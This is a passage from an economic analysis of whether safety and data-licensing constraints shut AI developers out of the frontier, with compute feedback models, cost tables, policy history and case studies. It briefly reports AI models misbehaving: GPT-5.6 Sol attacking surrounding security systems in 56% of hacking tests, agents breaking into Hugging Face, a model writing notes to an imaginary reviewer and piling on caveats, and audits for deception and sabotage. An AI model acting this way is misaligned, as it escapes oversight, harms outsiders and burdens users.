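Governments also impose delays. Shortly before the release of Fable 5, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Export controls then forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune reported. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argues that a dedicated regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval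 (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He may be right, but such queues would not disadvantage careful developers if every frontier developer had to join them.

### Revenue turned away

A developer may refuse a customer, a use or a whole market. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries where it does not sell. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A loss of $200 million a year would have been about 4% of Anthropic's revenue at the time. The loss probably grows with the business, and 4% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would be about $460 million.

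Anthropic also limited how the US military could use its models, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. It gave up nine weeks of general sales when it held back Mythos. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He does not say how much, and he has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large.

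A developer that refuses a customer loses revenue but saves the cost of serving that customer. When chips are short, it can serve another buyer with the same compute, so it may lose little profit. The loss is greater when the developer has spare capacity, or when the refused customer would have later bought much more.

### Which safety measures customers pay for

Safety measures are an expense, but some also improve the product. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the race to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, flattery or sabotage. A second model scores the results, which gives engineers a number to improve. Scores for misaligned behavior fell sharply during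 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable.

Rinehart does not explain why competition would reward alignment, but the most likely reason is that aligned models are more useful. In February, for example, Anthropic lost three days by discarding training in which the model had begun to leave notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code and pile caveats onto its answers. Programmers would have found both habits irritating, so discarding the training made the product better as well as safer. Competition for staff can also encourage responsible practices. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, those companies almost always become more interested in adopting it.

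The falling scores do not show that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart treats xAI as an exception, though it faces the same competition, and he warns that the trend may not continue as models grow more capable. Three months after he wrote, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The victims were outsiders, and customers have the least reason to pay to prevent harm to outsiders.

Customers will pay for an agent that stays within its instructions, protects their data and reports honestly whether its code works. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when a hacking task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to in 56% of the tests, while the later Astra never did. A company that runs an agent on its own network has good reason to prefer Astra. It gains much less from a filter on biological weapons content or a developer's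 refusal to sell to certain firms, which mostly benefit other people. Wrongful refusals are even harder to sell, because they inconvenience the customer and offer little in return.

A smaller developer needs less compute for classifiers and monitoring, but its need for staff and time does not shrink in the same way. Anthropic could move 150 engineers to security and keep operating, but the same move would take the entire staff of a 150-person start-up. The table is ordered roughly from the smallest cost to the largest for a big frontier developer that uses the better methods.

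| Cost | Size | Who bears it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous data | Under 1% of training compute, with no loss found on unrelated tasks | Developer, and possibly customers in nearby fields such as biology | Third parties |
| Safety training | From no measured loss to 31 points of accuracy, depending on the method | Developer and customers, through a weaker model | Customers and third parties |
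| Screening and monitoring | About 1% more compute and 0.05% of requests for Anthropic's classifiers; about 20% of monitored inference for OpenAI's internal system | Developer pays for the compute; customers put up with wrongful refusals | Mostly third parties, but also customers who use agents |
| Refused revenue | Low hundreds of millions of dollars for Anthropic's limits on Chinese-controlled firms | Developer and the refused customers | Third parties |
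| Testing, delays and halted training | Two weeks to more than six weeks per halt; full cost not published | Developer, its investors and waiting customers | Mostly third parties |

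## When a cost grows into exclusion

Most safeguards add little overhead, but if a lag in one generation of models cuts the compute budget for the next, even a small loss can grow large.

### Turning lost compute into lost time

Overheads and delays look like different kinds of cost, but frontier training runs grow so steadily that one can be converted into the other. Suppose the compute in a frontier run multiplies by *g* each year, and a developer loses a share *s* of its compute. Its runs are then the size that frontier runs were *t* years earlier, where

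*t* = −ln(1 − *s*) / ln(*g*).

In the other direction, a delay of *t* years equals losing a share 1 − *g*⁻ᵗ of compute.

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts growth at fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Time lost to a 5% overhead | Time lost to a 20% overhead | Compute equivalent of a 90-day delay |
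|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 10 days | 45 days | 36% |
| 5× (current estimate) | 12 days | 51 days | 33% |
| 4× | 14 days | 59 days | 29% |
| 2.5× | 20 days | 89 days | 20% |

The last row shows what may happen later. The total computing power of new AI chips sold grows only about 2.5 times a year. Leading laboratories have increased their compute faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects chip production to limit them more directly once that share is very large. Training runs have also been getting longer, but Epoch AI expects them to reach the longest sensible length, about nine months, around 2027. If growth slows, a developer will need more time to make up for an overhead but will lose less compute to a delay.

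At the current rate, the 1% overhead of Anthropic's redesigned classifiers is equivalent to a delay of about two days. The company's six-week postponement of pretraining is equivalent to losing 17% of its compute, or less if it makes up some of the time. The formula fits a delayed release less well, because a developer can hold back a finished model and keep training the next one.

### A simple feedback model

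The model below is an illustration, not a published result. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the constrained developer's effective compute divided by its rival's. Effective compute is the amount of compute adjusted for how efficiently a developer's methods use it. If *x* is zero, the two are level. Let *s* be the share of compute that the constraint takes in each generation, beyond any overhead the rival also pays. Then

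*x*(next) = *f* · *x* + ln(1 − *s*),

where *f* is the feedback strength. At *f* = 0 a lag has no effect on the next compute budget, and at *f* = 0.5 about half of it carries over. As long as *f* is below 1, the gap settles at ln(1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*). At 1 or above, a developer that starts level falls behind without limit. The table shows how much less effective compute it has than its rival if *s* is 5%.

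| Feedback strength | After 3 generations | After 10 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% less | 5% less | 5% less |
| 0.5 | 9% less | 10% less | 10% less |
| 0.9 | 13% less | 28% less | 40% less |
| 1 | 14% less | 40% less | No limit |
| 1.2 | 17% less | 74% less | No limit |

After three generations, weak and strong feedback still produce similar results. The frontier market is only a few generations old, so its record is still too short to determine the value of *f*.

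Unlike a permanent overhead, a single delay can leave a gap that shrinks over time. A developer that waits 90 days starts 33% behind, but if *f* is 0.5 and it faces no further delay or overhead, it is 18% behind after one generation and 9% behind after two. If *f* is 1, it never catches up.

Strong feedback can also protect a careful developer that is already ahead. If *f* is 1.2 and the overhead is 5%, a careful developer will extend its lead if its effective compute starts more than about 29% above its rival's.

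For small gaps, *f* is roughly *w* × *e*, where *w* is the share of a developer's compute budget that depends on revenue and *e* is the percentage of revenue it loses for each 1% it lags in effective compute. If a 1% lag costs 1.2% of revenue and half the budget depends on revenue, *f* is 0.6.

### How much revenue a lag costs

Many customers can leave quickly. In the survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of 170 active chatbot users used at least two AI models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) followed three releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Use of each new model jumped at once and leveled off within a few weeks. A late developer can therefore lose customers and win them back quickly. New releases don't always take customers from competitors. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mainly replaced older versions, while Google's Gemini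 2.0 brought in new demand.

Other customers stay with the model they already use. *State of AI* (2026), which examined 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that the first model to solve a real problem tends to keep its users because they build their work around it. They may also have long chat histories that are hard to move. A delay is therefore most harmful when it lets a competitor solve such a problem first. The difficulty of switching favors developers that already have customers, so it would help a careful market leader through a delay and hold back a careful newcomer.

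Prices suggest that buyers care a great deal about small differences in quality. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models, whose weights are not public, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. The paper attributes the difference partly to the trouble of switching, but switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter. More likely, many buyers will pay several times as much for somewhat better or more reliable answers. If so, a developer that lagged modestly could lose a lot of revenue, and *e* would be high.

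Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a formal model in which customers pay for how good an AI model is relative to the others, so each developer's improvements lower the value of its competitors' existing models. Developers also learn from user data. If they learn from new data faster than old data loses its value, even competitors that start out equal drift apart until one takes the market. This threshold resembles *f* = 1 in the simple model above. Zhang and Zhang tested their theory in simulations, so their results show that user data could tip the market, but not that it does.

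User data can also help the developer that is behind. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favor lagging firms if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough. A developer with a million conversations may learn more from the next thousand than a developer with a billion would.

### Who pays for the next chips

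*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) uses the term "compute feedback loop" for the cycle of revenue, compute and better models. Outside funding weakens this loop because it lets a developer buy chips before it has the revenue to pay for them.

Anthropic did this on a large scale. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

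Suppliers made this borrowing cheaper. The largest part of the chip debt that Broadcom guarantees, $24 billion, carries 5.75% interest. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, but at 8.5%. At that rate, the $24 billion would cost Anthropic $660 million more a year. Broadcom's support does not explain the whole difference, because the lenders without it are also repaid last. A developer without a strong supplier's backing might still be able to borrow, but it would get fewer chips for its money.

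Investors can also strengthen this feedback. If they expect a constrained developer to keep falling behind, they may withdraw before its revenue falls. But they don't always punish caution. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened as it spent heavily on compute, while Anthropic had shown more discipline. Anthropic's caution was about money rather than safety, but it left the company with less compute.

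Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had computing capacity equal to 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips, about a third less than OpenAI's 1.74 million. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still passed OpenAI's for the first time in 2026, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. If compute alone drove a strong feedback loop, Anthropic should have fallen further behind. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If capacity grew at the same rates, Anthropic would close a gap of a third in about 16 months.

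The revenue comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's position. You and Bye note that Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, also expected Anthropic to suffer because it had underestimated its compute needs. It did to some extent, since it had to rely on expensive short-term compute. Anthropic has shown that a developer can recover from a large compute shortage, but a very successful coding product helped it, and other constrained developers may not have one.

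### Is the market a natural monopoly?

The economists Vipra and Korinek predicted a drift toward natural monopoly. A little over a year later, they described fierce competition but still thought training costs could push the market toward natural monopoly. Suppose customers spend *M* on frontier models, developers keep a share *m* of that after the cost of serving them, and each developer must spend *F* on training. The market can then support at most *mM*/*F* developers of equal size. Rising training costs reduce that number and a growing market increases it. Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

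So far the market has kept up with rising training costs. Epoch AI estimates that these costs grow about 3.5-fold a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026 (You and Bye). These figures show no sign yet that the frontier has room for fewer developers.

However, most of that revenue went to two companies. By You and Bye's estimate, every other specialist model developer earned less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. Another Epoch AI study found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A market that could support several developers of equal size may still be too small to support one with 2% of the sales.

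Usage has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over three years, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The four largest developers still held 81%. Newcomers can also reach the frontier if they have enough money. xAI had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

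### Catching up and changing places

Developers can catch up with less money because each extra dollar of compute tends to buy less improvement than the one before. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, lists these diminishing returns and the falling price of compute among the forces working against concentration. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that extra spending on training was giving leading laboratories less and less advantage over open models.

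The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a four-month lag is equivalent to having about 41% less compute, close to the gap that a 5% overhead would eventually cause at *f* = 0.9. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

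A follower that can study the leader's methods and train on its outputs may stay within a year of the frontier with far fewer chips. This limits how far a constrained developer is likely to fall behind in ability, though it does not guarantee revenue. Following the leader helps less when the constraint is on data, because a developer that insists on permission to use data may be unwilling to train on a rival's outputs.

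The lead also changes often. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the top score switched between OpenAI and Google four times from August 2025 to March 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by November the top two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the earlier leads were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but no developer was steadily widening its lead. This is good evidence against very strong feedback among the richest developers. We can't infer much from it about smaller developers, since none of them were competing for the top score.

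### What the model leaves out

Better methods can outweigh a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 1% as much training compute as xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier. Kimi still scored slightly higher. The Grok estimate is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in compute. The simple model includes better methods as effective compute, but it doesn't cover where they come from.

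Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a lab with better models uses them to build the next ones faster. This would raise *f* even for a developer that never runs short of money. Holding back a release does not stop staff from using the model, so the loop continues. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in its own research interrupts the loop, so a short wait like this could matter more in future than a longer delay in sales.

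Customers may also pay extra for a constraint. In the model, a 5% overhead is fully offset, whatever the value of *f*, if the constraint also brings in enough new business to raise the compute budget by 5.3%. *Dream machine* (2026) predicts that by 2031 developers of models trained with consent may win business customers by promising to cover their legal costs if someone sues over the training data. The forecast is tentative, and large developers can offer legal protection too.

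The model also ignores the possibility that a developer runs out of money. In practice, a developer must cover its fixed costs or persuade someone else to, so it can fail even when *f* is well below 1. A company with $50 billion in financing could survive with 10% less compute than its rival, but a start-up might not if its next loan depends on matching that rival's model.

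## What has happened to developers that accepted constraints

No frontier developer is publicly known to have closed, sold itself or stopped training models because it accepted a safety or data constraint. Several start-ups gave up for other reasons. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI, which then stopped building its own large models from scratch. None of the three was known for stricter limits than its rivals. Adept said that continuing alone would have meant spending much of its time raising money for training. These exits suggest that the price of compute drives out small developers whether or not they accept constraints. Most of the evidence about constraints therefore comes from companies that stayed in the market.

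### Anthropic's growth and rank

Anthropic is the main test for safety constraints, and it hasn't fallen behind. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in November. Quarter-over-quarter growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its models have kept up too. Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

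Anthropic seems to have lost a great deal by delaying one early release. It says it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won most of the consumer market. Anthropic later made up the revenue, largely by selling to businesses and programmers, but it didn't win back those consumers. This fits the pattern on OpenRouter, where the first model to solve a problem tends to keep its users.

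OpenAI halted some of its training in July and August 2026. It has said that pausing hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). By mid-November, its newest model was level with Anthropic's.

Developers with better grades for safety practice also tend to be more successful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes an index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. These three also make the strongest public models. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers relied largely on public documents, and the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. The link between grades and success may also be mainly due to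 rich companies being able to hire more people to test models and write policies.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

A developer can stay in the lead by dropping its constraint, and Anthropic dropped an important one. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined a series of AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The levels were loosely modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised to stop training stronger models, or to delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A footnote added that another company's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Claude acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible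 Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, explains that later versions, up to 2.2, kept the basic design. But in March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes.

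Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed the promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's own plans can differ greatly from what it recommends for the industry. For a model that could help well-funded experts make new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model. It recommends that the industry go further and give a strong argument that even such experts could not cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the model. The new version of its policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside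 reviewers, and grade itself against public safety goals, though it calls the goals nonbinding.

Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem, in which each party would accept a burden if it could be sure that the others would too. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen."

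In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for action by others. The federal government had done little. Some of the safeguards Anthropic might need later were beyond any single company, and it cited the research organization RAND's view that security against the most capable state hackers is currently impossible. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

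Anthropic loosened a written safety promise before meeting its terms and named its rivals as a reason, making this the clearest known case of a safety constraint being weakened under competition. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He considers competitive pressure an oversimplified explanation, but not a wrong one.

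However, Anthropic was reacting to pressure it expected to face. It wrote that the safeguards it had introduced so far came "at reasonable costs," and it did not say that any supplier, customer or investor had asked for the change. It has also continued to delay its own work, including Mythos and the pretraining run.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

The 2026 policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if every rival near the frontier can show that its own risks are under control and Anthropic can't yet do the same. A leader can delay somewhat and stay ahead, and a developer loses less by waiting when its rivals are being careful too. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is level or close behind, which is when a pause would set it back most and a race to the bottom would be most likely to start.

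Developers had written such exceptions before. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, because its own model would then add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. The best-known exception is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which took its current form in April 2025.

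| Policy | What would let the developer relax | Conditions it set for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is heading for imminent catastrophe | Consult governments and make the case publicly |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
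| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A careless rival is level or close behind, so no promise to delay applies | Keep to its own safety plans and publish risk reports |

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the later three, but they still let it weaken its safeguards as rivals release models with weaker ones. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10. If OpenAI is at 8 and a rival releases a dangerous model at 4, OpenAI could drop to 5. If another rival then releases one at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. The condition about overall risk might not stop this, because the more danger rivals' models already pose, the less another one adds. Clauses like these show what developers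 fear, but they would be evidence of actual pressure only if a developer used one.

OpenAI also began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking ability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so the rewrite alone does not show that it is weakening its rules. But a company that revises its rules just as they start to constrain it will be tempted to make them easier to meet.

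Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts." Competition is a plausible common cause. Another is that all four companies made their promises before anyone knew how to test for the dangers, then found some of the promises unworkable.

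The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has tracked a different set of promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group concluded that companies had not fully kept their word, though it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons. Competition is a weaker excuse here because the leading companies had made the same promise together, and writing a policy takes almost no compute.

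### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic has kept some limits even when the Pentagon objected. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

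Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. The weaker scaling policy came into force on the day of the meeting, so within one week Anthropic loosened one safety constraint and risked a government contract to keep another.

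OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. Many consumers sided with Anthropic, and downloads of its Claude app rose sharply. By the end of February, Claude was the top free iPhone app in the United States.

On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation restricts defense contractors' use of Claude on Pentagon work. The Pentagon argued that neither the military nor its suppliers could rely on a company that might withdraw its product over "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). By that reasoning, almost any supplier that reserves the right to refuse certain uses of its product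 could be a security risk.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26 (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026)). She ruled for it again in August, finding that the government could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic mainly for criticizing the government's views (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)).

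An appeals court in Washington declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation while the case went on, though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On September 25 the court voted two to one to uphold the designation. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk in the department's systems. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

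The label made it harder for Anthropic to work with government clients and to compete, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which takes in that much in a little over a day at its third-quarter rate. Lost business with defense contractors may have been worth more, but nobody has published a figure. The rise in downloads suggests that some customers favor a company for setting limits once they hear about them. But free downloads bring in little money, and the publicity alone might have caused some of them.

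This was a penalty for a safety constraint, but it came from a customer's power rather than a rival's control of chips or data, so opening up the supply of compute would not have prevented it. A smaller developer that depended on one government contract might not have survived. Anthropic's technical lead gave it some protection. In May, officials were looking for ways to use Mythos against cyber threats while government lawyers were defending the label in court.

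### The charge that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company"

Some critics doubt that Anthropic counts as a constrained developer. On November 18, 2026, as the company prepared to go public, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit it.

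The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also signed the statement and promoted it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Other signers include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers don't all want the same thing. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, points out that Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice for faster AI development, signed alongside people who have spent years warning about AI. A few signers, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, have worked for companies that compete or do business with Anthropic.

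Anthropic had already defended the weaker pledges in February, with its argument about collective action. The company explained that change in a long public post, so "quietly" is a poor description of it. Its policy page also lists three further revisions by the end of May, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. The complaint about lobbying has more support. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted and judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also credited the company with good decisions made at substantial cost.

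If Anthropic is no more careful than its rivals, we can't use its growth to judge whether careful developers survive. If a reputation for safety does attract investors, employees and customers, as the critics' complaint about branding implies, it may offset some of the disadvantage of accepting a constraint. But outsiders find it hard to check how careful a developer is, so a company could get much of the same benefit by looking careful.

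### Developers that use only permitted data

Anthropic's record is even weaker evidence about the effects of data constraints. Anthropic is the best-known example of a developer that accepted safety constraints, but its settlement over pirated books shows that it did not accept a strict limit on data. The developers that did accept one are either much smaller or make most of their money from something else.

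Apertus came out in September 2025. Swiss public institutions paid for it, so the team does not need sales to fund its next training run. In the feedback model from the previous section, the share of its compute budget that depends on revenue is close to zero, so losing customers to a better model or winning new ones would hardly change how much compute the team can buy. The telecommunications company Swisscom offers Apertus to business customers, though at release the model trailed the best open-weight models of 2024 in mathematics and coding.

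Nonprofit and university researchers built Comma as an experiment, not to win customers from frontier developers. Neither project has been driven out of the market, but both lacked the means to compete at the frontier from the start.

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, is the largest commercial example. It launched its Firefly image generator in March 2023 and said it had trained the model on its own stock-photo library, openly licensed work and material whose copyright had expired. It promises to cover some business customers' legal costs if someone sues over Firefly's images. Adobe said in April 2025 that people had used Firefly to make more than 22 billion images and other items. Adobe can afford to limit its training data this way because it owns one of the largest collections of licensed pictures and earns more than $20 billion a year from software subscriptions. A start-up that wanted to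 do the same would have to license a comparable collection, so in this case the moat protects the developer that accepted the constraint.

Adobe's constraint is looser than it sounds. Many photographers had uploaded their work before image generators existed and had agreed only to the library's general terms. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images came from AI systems, including Midjourney, a rival that trained on images from across the web. In 2025 Adobe kept the rule for its own models but began selling access in the Firefly app to models from OpenAI, Google and others that don't follow it. Customers evidently wanted something Firefly alone didn't offer, though this may have been a wider choice of styles as much as higher quality.

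Moonvalley, a start-up that makes video for film studios, has no such library. In July 2025 it released a video generator called Marey, which it said it had trained only on licensed footage. That month it raised $84 million from investors including the cloud company CoreWeave, so at least one supplier of compute was willing to invest in a developer with a strict data rule. Anthropic spent about $84 million on compute every day and a half in the second quarter of 2026. Moonvalley also competes with Google, which can train on YouTube videos that other developers are not allowed to use. Moonvalley's best customers are studios that own valuable copyrights and fear lawsuits, and they may accept a somewhat weaker model in exchange for legal safety.

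Developers that train only on licensed or openly licensed work can find paying customers for image and video models, but no developer of frontier language models has publicly adopted that rule. It could be too expensive at the frontier, or courts and customers may not yet have given developers enough reason to try it.

### How much a few cases can prove

Anthropic's growth disproves the claim that safety constraints always exclude a developer from the frontier, but it is much weaker evidence about how often they do. Suppose five developers that accept constraints each try to reach the frontier, with a 20% chance of success if constraints do no harm and a 10% chance if they do. At least one would succeed 67% of the time in the first case and 41% in the second. Seeing at least one success would therefore raise the odds that constraints are harmless by a factor of only about 1.6. These numbers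 are invented, but similar ones would give a similar result.

Surviving developers are also easier to find than failed ones. A team that never raised its first round of funding because investors disliked its safety rules would leave almost no public trace. Anthropic did not begin as a typical small developer, either. Its founders had led important work at OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in it early, so it had unusually good access to compute from the start.

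Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without its constraints. It might have taken the consumer market in 2022 and be larger today. It might also have failed to recruit some of its best researchers, many of whom joined because of its stated purpose. xAI, another well-funded developer with fewer limits, is a fairly good comparison. It received a failing safety grade and reached the frontier quickly, yet by 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, was renting spare chips to Anthropic. This is the opposite of what the moat claim predicts, though the two companies differ in too many ways for it to show that caution is an advantage.

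There is not even a rough comparison for data constraints, because Apertus, Comma and Moonvalley all had too little compute to reach the frontier, whatever data rules they followed.

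## Antitrust remedies and mandated access

Governments could get more compute or data to developers like Apertus and Moonvalley by requiring the owners to share them, splitting up companies that both supply developers and compete with them, or buying compute themselves. Most of these remedies would help careless developers as much as careful ones.

### What equal access can change

Suppose a careful developer spends 5% of its compute on safeguards that its rival skips. In the feedback model, with a feedback strength of 0.9, the careful developer eventually has 40% less effective compute than the rival. Guaranteed access to chips or data would make the careful developer's next budget depend less on how well its last model sold. If that lowered the feedback strength to 0.5, the eventual gap would shrink to 10%. With no feedback, the gap would still be 5%, because the rival would still be skipping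 the safeguards.

Cheaper compute for everyone does not change the gap between a careful developer and its rival. If the price of chips falls by 10%, both can buy 11% more of them with the same budget. The careful developer gains on its rival only if it was about to run out of money and the lower price keeps it in business.

### The order to share Google's search data

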